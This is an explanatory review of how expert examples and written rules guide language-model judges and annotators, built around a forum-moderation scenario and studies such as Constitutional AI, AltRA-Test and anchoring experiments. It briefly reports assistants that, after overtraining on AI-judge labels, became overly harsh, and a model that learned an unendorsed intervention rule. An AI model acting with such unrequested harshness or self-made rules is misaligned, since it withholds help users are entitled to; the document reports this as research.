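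One of their experiments does use true labels. The researchers asked models whether new pieces were by a particular writer, for 12 writers of humorous pieces. They gave the models either six pieces by the writer and six by other people, or a description of the writer's voice that another model had written from the writer's work. For the four models in the planned comparison, the examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain. But the results differed by model: Llama-3.1-8B did 7.5 points worse with the examples, while the three larger models did between 4.6 and 6.9 points better. With only 12 writers, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that examples can help a capable model when the labels come from somebody other than the model.

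### Drawing the rules from what experts did

If experts can't state their rules, perhaps a model can read their decisions and write the rules for them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real online conversations between tutors and children in grades one to five. Each conversation ends with a mistake by the child, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2, and comes with both a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

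Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step framework. Cho and colleagues used this framework to represent what experts can put into words. To find out what else experts know, they gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. For comparison, they also had it write a list without seeing any conversations.

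GPT-4o then followed each list to reply to new mistakes, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care, and sounding human. Replies based on the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' framework, and 0.28 points higher than those based on the list GPT-4o had written without conversations. Forcing the list into three steps, to match the framework, lowered the score by 0.09 points.

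In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies after reading one of the lists or none. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts', averaged over usefulness and care:

| Guidance | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 0.46 |
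| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations, any number | −0.09 |

Everyone in this experiment saw three solved conversations, even the people who got no guidance. The group with the largest gap therefore had three cases but no explanation. Since every group saw cases, the experiment can't show whether the cases helped.

These higher scores don't show closer agreement with the experts. In the first experiment, the guided GPT-4o outscored the expert teachers by 0.68 points. A method for reproducing expert judgement can't do better than the experts, so the scores must be measuring something other than agreement with them. Most of the advantage over the experts' framework was in the ratings for care, and the difference in usefulness was not significant in either experiment. The steps from the conversations included an explicit instruction to acknowledge the child's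 effort, and about 60% of the replies based on them opened with a phrase such as "Good try". GPT-4o may simply give higher ratings to replies that open this way. Eight experienced tutors who rated 40 of the replies ranked them in broadly the same order as GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.71), but agreed with it less closely on usefulness (0.54).

A further check makes it less certain that GPT-4o uncovered anything tacit. When it followed general advice from two university teaching websites on correcting students, its overall scores were not significantly different from its scores with the steps from the conversations. The steps from the conversations did make its replies more useful, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which is probably the best evidence that the conversations contributed something specific to mathematics.

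The method needs a fair number of cases and a capable model. Guidance drawn from one to three conversations scored low and inconsistently, while guidance from larger samples scored consistently high. The main results held for two Claude models from 2025, but the experts' own framework worked better with the older Claude 3 Haiku. Cho and colleagues did not compare the extracted steps with a prompt that simply showed GPT-4o the experts' replies, so it is unknown whether the rules were better than the cases they came from.

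### Repairing the rules

A codebook may produce poor results because it is unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, three people and 165 crowd workers apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. The three people were the authors, all doctoral students, who labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them, so that they had no information the models lacked.

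Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. When the students split over a text, the models also tended to split over it, which suggests that the text or the codebook was ambiguous. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose substantially, both among the students and between the students and the more capable models.

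This matters for examples as well, since the label on an ambiguous text records only one person's reading, while a clearer rule can settle every text of the same kind. But a clearer rule can also be a worse one. If a moderator defined a hostile comment as one that contains a word from a fixed list, everyone would agree on every comment but miss most of the hostility. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this tension. Higher agreement shows that people and models apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule captures what the original researchers had in mind.

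They advise applying the codebook by hand to a small random sample, revising it, and then running several models and reviewing the texts where the models disagree. This process depends on cases, but it uses them to revise the rules rather than including them in the prompt.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) automates much of the same work. The task is to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts, for which detailed guidelines already exist. A model annotates ten documents that experts have already annotated, and the software finds the most common type of difference. The model compares these errors with cases it got right, explains the pattern, and turns the explanation into a general rule with an exception. It then adds the rule to the guidelines and annotates the ten documents again. The software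 discards any revision that doesn't improve the match with the experts, and the loop stops when the match is good enough or no longer improves.

In one round, the model had been skipping conditions such as anaemia and a rash when they appeared in lists of a patient's features. The new rule was to mark every condition in such a list except vague terms like "symptoms". Ten documents are enough to reveal this kind of systematic error, and an expert can read and correct the rule, unlike ten examples.

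Kim and colleagues tested the guidelines on 100 other documents, with models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. They conclude that adding the guidelines to the prompt improved the annotations and that the loop could refine the guidelines further, though they see a lot of room for improvement. They had first tried smaller models, which followed the refined guidelines unreliably and showed no consistent gain.

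### Rules that a computer can follow

Some rules are so precise that they can be applied without a language model. Many clinical guidelines work like a flow chart that leads from the stage of a cancer, a test result and earlier treatments to a recommendation. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model read the patient's record and fill in the facts the guideline requires. Ordinary program code then followed the guideline, and the model wrote up the result.

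They compared this with methods in which the model itself followed the same guideline. Some of those used a single call, and others used several models in discussion or repeated rounds of checking. The table gives accuracy on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions, and agreement with the correct conclusion on MEGA-CDP, both in per cent:

| Who follows the guideline | MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | MedGUIDE, Llama-3.1-8B | MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | MEGA-CDP, Llama-3.1-8B |
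|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in one call | 68.8 | 66.7 | 83.2 | 74.3 |
| The model, best elaborate method | 69.4 | 68.9 | 83.7 | 75.0 |
| Program code | 69.7 | 69.3 | 96.3 | 92.2 |

On MEGA-CDP, code made a large difference, while extra reasoning by the model made almost none. On MedGUIDE, the margin was under half a point because the guideline often leaves the model to choose among several options. Code needed far fewer model calls there, averaging 2 per case, compared with 20.7 for one of the methods that use discussion.

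Code can't correct a model's misreading of the record. In a third test, on lung cancer, code raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at determining the exact stage from 3.4% to 31.9% on the English cases, but the model still got about two-thirds of them wrong. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably follow a written guideline much more reliably. The study is also of little use for judging moderation, because nobody can turn "hostile" into program code.

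### Choosing between cases and rules

Past decisions seem most useful when there are many of them, new cases resemble old ones, and the standard is local and mostly unwritten. The Reddit communities met these conditions. The model must also be able to compare new cases with old ones, which the model in the autism study couldn't do reliably.

Written rules are a better choice than past decisions when experts can state the steps, when an item has no close precedent, or when the policy has just changed. After a policy change, somebody has to relabel the old decisions before a model can safely use them. If the steps are precise enough, code should apply them instead of a model.

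Most organisations will want both written rules and past decisions, and the order in which they add them seems to matter more than the proportions. The gardening moderator could collect the comments on which the model and the moderators disagree, and look for what the errors have in common. If the pattern can be stated in a sentence, such as "mockery of a member counts as hostile even when it is phrased as a joke", it belongs in the rules. The comments that no such rule covers are better kept as precedents.

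None of these studies compares showing a model a set of expert decisions, giving it a written rule distilled from those same decisions, and giving it both. A forum with a few hundred past moderation decisions could run this comparison, using some to write the rule and serve as examples in the prompt, and the rest to score the results. If the written rule does as well as the examples, the moderator should prefer it, because the members can read it.

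## How can experts control automated decisions through examples?

A single comment labelled by a moderator and included in the prompt as an example can influence thousands of later decisions that no moderator reads. Whether moderators stay in control depends largely on the procedures around the prompt, including what they can see while they label and how they learn of the model's mistakes.

### From a label to a decision

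Suppose the gardening forum has three moderators and wants a language model to judge its 5,000 comments a month. The moderators draw 200 comments at random for testing. They fill the exemplar pool with 100 comments that members have reported, since a random sample would contain very few hostile ones. Each moderator labels all 300 without seeing the others' labels and writes a short reason for each decision.

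Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide for programmers, recommends a similar routine. The experts agree on written criteria, label 30 to 50 items and explain each label. If their agreement (kappa) is below 0.61, they study the items they disagreed on and revise the criteria. Developers then put a few of the labelled items into the judge's prompt and keep 15 to 20 unused ones for a final test. A test that small will catch only a very bad judge, because a judge that gets 18 of 20 items right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

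The written reasons are useful because they can go into the prompt with the labels. *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (Willison, 2024) summarises the engineer Hamel Husain's advice that each reason should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. "Remove: rude" would be too brief, but "Remove: the advice about slugs is sound, but it mocks the member who asked" would be detailed enough because it shows which feature decided the case.

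Next, the moderators discuss the comments they disagreed on. Sometimes one of them has missed the context, or the rule is unclear and they rewrite it. Their standards may also have shifted, since people tend to refine their criteria as they grade, so they should recheck the comments they labelled first. Chrome for Developers suggests that an expert who works alone relabel a random tenth of the items a week later, without looking at the old labels.

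The agreed cases from the reported comments go into the pool, and the random sample stays out of it. Five examples per prompt is a reasonable start, but a policy with many labels needs more. Majumdar and colleagues wanted ten precedents for each of Bluesky's nine unsafe labels and ten safe posts for contrast. That was too much for the open models they tested, so they split the job into three calls. The call for hostile posts covered intolerance, rudeness and threats, so it contained 40 precedents, including the ten safe posts. Posts with several images also took up a lot of space, so the researchers cut the written policy down to the labels themselves.

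Finally, the moderators run the judge on the 200 test comments and compare its answers with their own. They can also run a corrupted-label control to check that their decisions affect the judge's answers. If the results are good enough, they start using the judge on live comments.

### Finding the judge's mistakes

Suppose that in its first month the judge removes 100 comments and keeps 4,900. The moderators label 50 of the removed comments and 200 of the kept ones, mixed together and without seeing the judge's decisions. They would have kept 10 of the 50, so about 20 of the 100 removals were wrong. They would have removed 2 of the 200, which suggests the judge missed about 49 hostile comments. With only two found, the true number could be from about 6 to 175, but the moderators would have found none of them by reviewing only the removals.

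The moderators then revise the rules or add some of the misjudged comments to the pool with the right labels. They rerun the test and undo the change if agreement falls.

LangSmith, a product for testing and monitoring software built on language models, automates part of this loop. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, a reviewer who disagrees with a judge's score can correct it and attach an explanation. The software stores the item, the corrected score and the explanation in a dataset, and inserts examples from that dataset into the judge's later prompts. It uses five examples by default and picks them at random if the dataset holds more. Reviewers can also edit the stored examples. LangChain presents this as a way to bring the judge closer to human preferences, but the guide gives no measurements.

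The design has some predictable weaknesses. If the dataset holds 80 corrections, each has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing among the five in a prompt, so a moderator may correct a mistake and see the judge repeat it the next day. The dataset also fills up with cases the judge got wrong. If the judge is too lenient, nearly all the corrections will say "remove", and the labels in the prompt will no longer be balanced.

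### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer first

A more serious objection is that the experts' corrections may be biased. Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that people who see a model's score before forming their own opinion anchor on it, meaning that they stay too close to that score. If their corrections then become few-shot examples, the examples repeat the model's earlier judgements but are treated as the expert's.

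Showing moderators the judge's decisions before they label can raise measured agreement without any change in the judge. Suppose a moderator who labels 100 comments alone disagrees with the judge on 20 of them. If the same moderator sees the judge's decisions first and corrects only 12, the other 8 are recorded as confirmed, and measured agreement rises from 80% to 88%.

As evidence, Dietz cites *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), which tested this order of events with invented court cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also received an assessment from a supposed AI system, which was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's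 assessment and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first.

| Result | AI assessment first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the wrong assessment | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

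Seeing a wrong assessment first clearly made people's own judgements worse, mostly by making them unsure. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, while 58 gave the correct answer and the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium". Dietz therefore overstates the result by describing it as blind agreement with the machine, and Agudo and colleagues themselves report that they found no excessive compliance.

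In the second experiment, 260 participants rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Three of the AI's assessments were wrong. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for people who hadn't. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8, respectively. When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference, so the benefit in the last row of the table may not be real.

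A ten-point shift could easily change the verdict on a borderline comment, but it would change few verdicts on comments full of threats. Borderline comments are often the most informative ones to have in the pool.

Judging first did not protect people's final decisions from a wrong assessment. In the first experiment, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right on their own, but only 43.2% were still right after seeing the wrong assessment. The label a moderator gives before seeing the judge's decision is therefore the one worth keeping.

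The participants were not experts, and they judged defendants rather than labelling text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested labelling directly by asking 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama and often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. The models also scored higher when evaluated against these assisted labels. The task was subjective, so the assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. But they were less independent of the models, so a test set made this way would overstate the judge's performance.

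### Getting help without the anchor

Experts may not save time by checking and fixing a model's labels instead of judging from scratch. Chrome for Developers recommends this method as faster, but Schroeder and colleagues found no time saving. For the New York conversations, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although the second group also had to rate the suggestions.

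In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 pieces of text, and their agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. The researchers then tried having them label without seeing the model's answers, but went back to showing them the answers for another 160 texts. Agreement measured this way partly reflects the influence of the model's answers on the annotators.

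*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of texts that reveal something about their speaker, uses a better order in which annotators label the texts before they see the model's answers. An expert later reviews the disagreements. This catches the annotators' mistakes as well as the model's. For example, the model found the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence complaining that something didn't look vegetarian, which the original annotators had missed. On the disputed texts, the annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. These figures make the annotators look worse than they were overall, because mistakes were likely in the disputed texts.

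For the forum, this means storing each moderator's first label before the software shows the judge's. When the two differ, a second moderator can choose between them without knowing which came from the judge. Warning moderators that the judge can make mistakes may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that such warnings made non-experts less likely to pick up an AI's bias in a simulated medical task.

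Dietz considers independent labelling safer than correction but also slow, tiring and inconsistent, especially when one score has to sum up a long answer. The proposed alternative is for experts to list the information a good answer must contain and for the model to look for it. This suits factual answers. Moderators could similarly underline the words that make a comment hostile, although nobody seems to have tested that as a source of examples.

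### When experts disagree

Discussion won't settle every dispute. Two moderators may see "typical rose people" as banter and the third as an insult, even though all three understand the rule. The label the forum stores for that comment determines whose view the judge learns.

When experts disagree, the usual solution is to use the majority label, which Chrome for Developers recommends when there are three or more experts. This gives the judge a single clear standard. But if the same two moderators outvote the third on every joke of this kind, the third moderator's view has no weight in the pool, rather than a third. Relying on one expert goes further and leaves out everyone else's views. Husain prefers it because it keeps the labels consistent, while Chrome for Developers warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It makes most sense where one person already has the final say.

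A forum can also keep separate pools for separate groups. Chen and Zhang did this for people who had been targets of toxic content, drawing their precedents only from that group's own ratings. Separate pools preserve a minority's standard, but each group has to supply enough labels. Someone also has to decide which pool applies to a comment that both groups will read, and that choice can matter more than the examples in the pools.

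Another option is to record the dissent, for instance as "keep, two to one", with a reason from each side. The software can then leave split cases out of the prompt and send similar new comments to a person. The comment about rose people stays up, so the dissenter gains no power over that decision. But the forum can later see that it has outvoted the same person forty times on the same issue, which it couldn't see from majority labels alone.

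### When can a judge stand in for an annotator?

The moderators may eventually want the judge to replace one of them. Accuracy against the majority label is a poor guide to whether it can, because each moderator also disagrees with the majority now and then, so the judge doesn't need a perfect score to match them. The AltRA-Test of Omar and colleagues instead compares the agreement among people with the agreement after a model replaces one of them.

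The software draws a random sample of the labelled items, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel, in which the model has replaced one of three people. A small loss is acceptable, up to a margin that depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

The software does this 300 times. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement, plus the margin, is higher than the human panel's in at least 95% of the samples.

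On one collection of rated summaries, the human alpha was 0.60, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04, and the mixed panel's alpha has to be convincingly above 0.56. With GPT-5.6 Terra and step-by-step prompting, the panel reached only 0.54. On the loneliness data, the human alpha was 0.90, so the margin is 0.01. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the panel reached 0.69 even with five examples, far short of the required 0.89.

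In simulations with 200 items, models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5%. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time. Omar and colleagues also had one real dataset with known answers, small photographs that people had sorted with 94% accuracy on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

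The test can't detect errors that the model shares with the people. It also assumes that the human labels are independent of the judge's decisions. If the moderators saw those decisions while labelling, their labels already reflect them, and the test will be easier for the judge to pass.

A pass is also weak evidence that a model reflects the judgements of minorities. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within each group. They tried this on ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies were, from annotators in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with everyone's labels combined, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Each model is tested 13 times in this version,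 so a single failure may only reflect noise, but three models failing in the same group deserves a closer look.

### When verdicts become training data

Developers also use judges to label material for training other models, so a few examples in a judge's prompt can influence those models too. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, in which Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. The prompt began with a few solved examples of the same task. The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to the two replies as the label.

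They produced 182,831 comparisons this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used the combined data to train a preference model, which scores replies. They then trained the assistant with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Crowdworkers judged this assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback.

The same few examples, or others like them, therefore preceded each of the 182,831 judgements. The principles and these examples were the only human guidance on harm, with the principles probably supplying most of the content and the examples most of the format. Training also exaggerated the judge's preferences. Assistants trained for too long became overly harsh or told most users who wrote harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities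 were close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), researchers show a language model some randomly chosen pairs of answers, each with the correct verdict, and have it write programs that judge new pairs. The programs run without the examples, but their code contains whatever the model learned from them.

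Current pipelines can use several models in sequence. *How2Everything* (2026) collected 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5 on whether written instructions contained a serious failure, and used them to train a judge with 8 billion parameters. That judge then supplied the scores for training other models. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a human-labelled set and with the human majority on 80.5%. If an expert's five examples guided the first model in such a pipeline, they could affect all 73,000 verdicts, the small judge and every model trained with it. Replacing a bad example later would change none of these until someone collected new verdicts and trained the models again.

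The judge is therefore worth checking before any training starts. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) skipped this check when training a model to facilitate group discussions, and the model learned from a judge whose kappa with human annotators was only 0.29. The model ended up with a written rule to intervene after a fixed number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed. After the researchers studied the disagreements and revised the judge's criteria, kappa rose to 0.70. That figure comes from 50 decisions and is probably too high if those decisions also guided the revision.

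The final test must be independent too. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses about 120,000 labels from a larger model and a small number from people to train a system to spot misleading advertisements. It tests the system on about 2,000 labels that specialists had corrected. If the specialists saw the original labels while correcting them, the test may favour systems that resemble whatever produced those labels.

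### Keeping the pool up to date

A pool of examples that works today can stop working when the provider replaces the model. Chrome for Developers advises realigning a judge after any such change. Before switching models, the forum should rerun its 200 test comments and compare individual decisions as well as the total, because the total can stay the same when new errors replace old ones.

A change of policy takes more work. If the forum decides that mocking a member counts as hostile even when it is a joke, some of the "keep" labels in the pool are now wrong, and outdated examples can do more harm than none. The moderators need to find the kept comments that contain mockery and independently relabel them. They must do the same with the test set, or a judge that follows the new policy will appear to have got worse. They should also record each case's date and the version of the rules used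 to label it, so that the next change is easier.

Systems that rely on stored cases don't need retraining when a policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents one that retrieves 16 past cases and decides by a vote with thresholds, without a language model making the final decision. On hateful content, it reached 88.0% precision and 90.0% recall, compared with 80.6% and 84.8% for a fine-tuned model and 65.4% and 64.7% for a prompt with a fixed set of examples. These scores don't measure how easy each system is to update, but a forum using a case-based system could adopt a new policy by relabelling cases, while the fine-tuned model would need another round of training.

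Whoever can edit the pool can change the decisions, so the forum should limit that access and keep a record of every edit.
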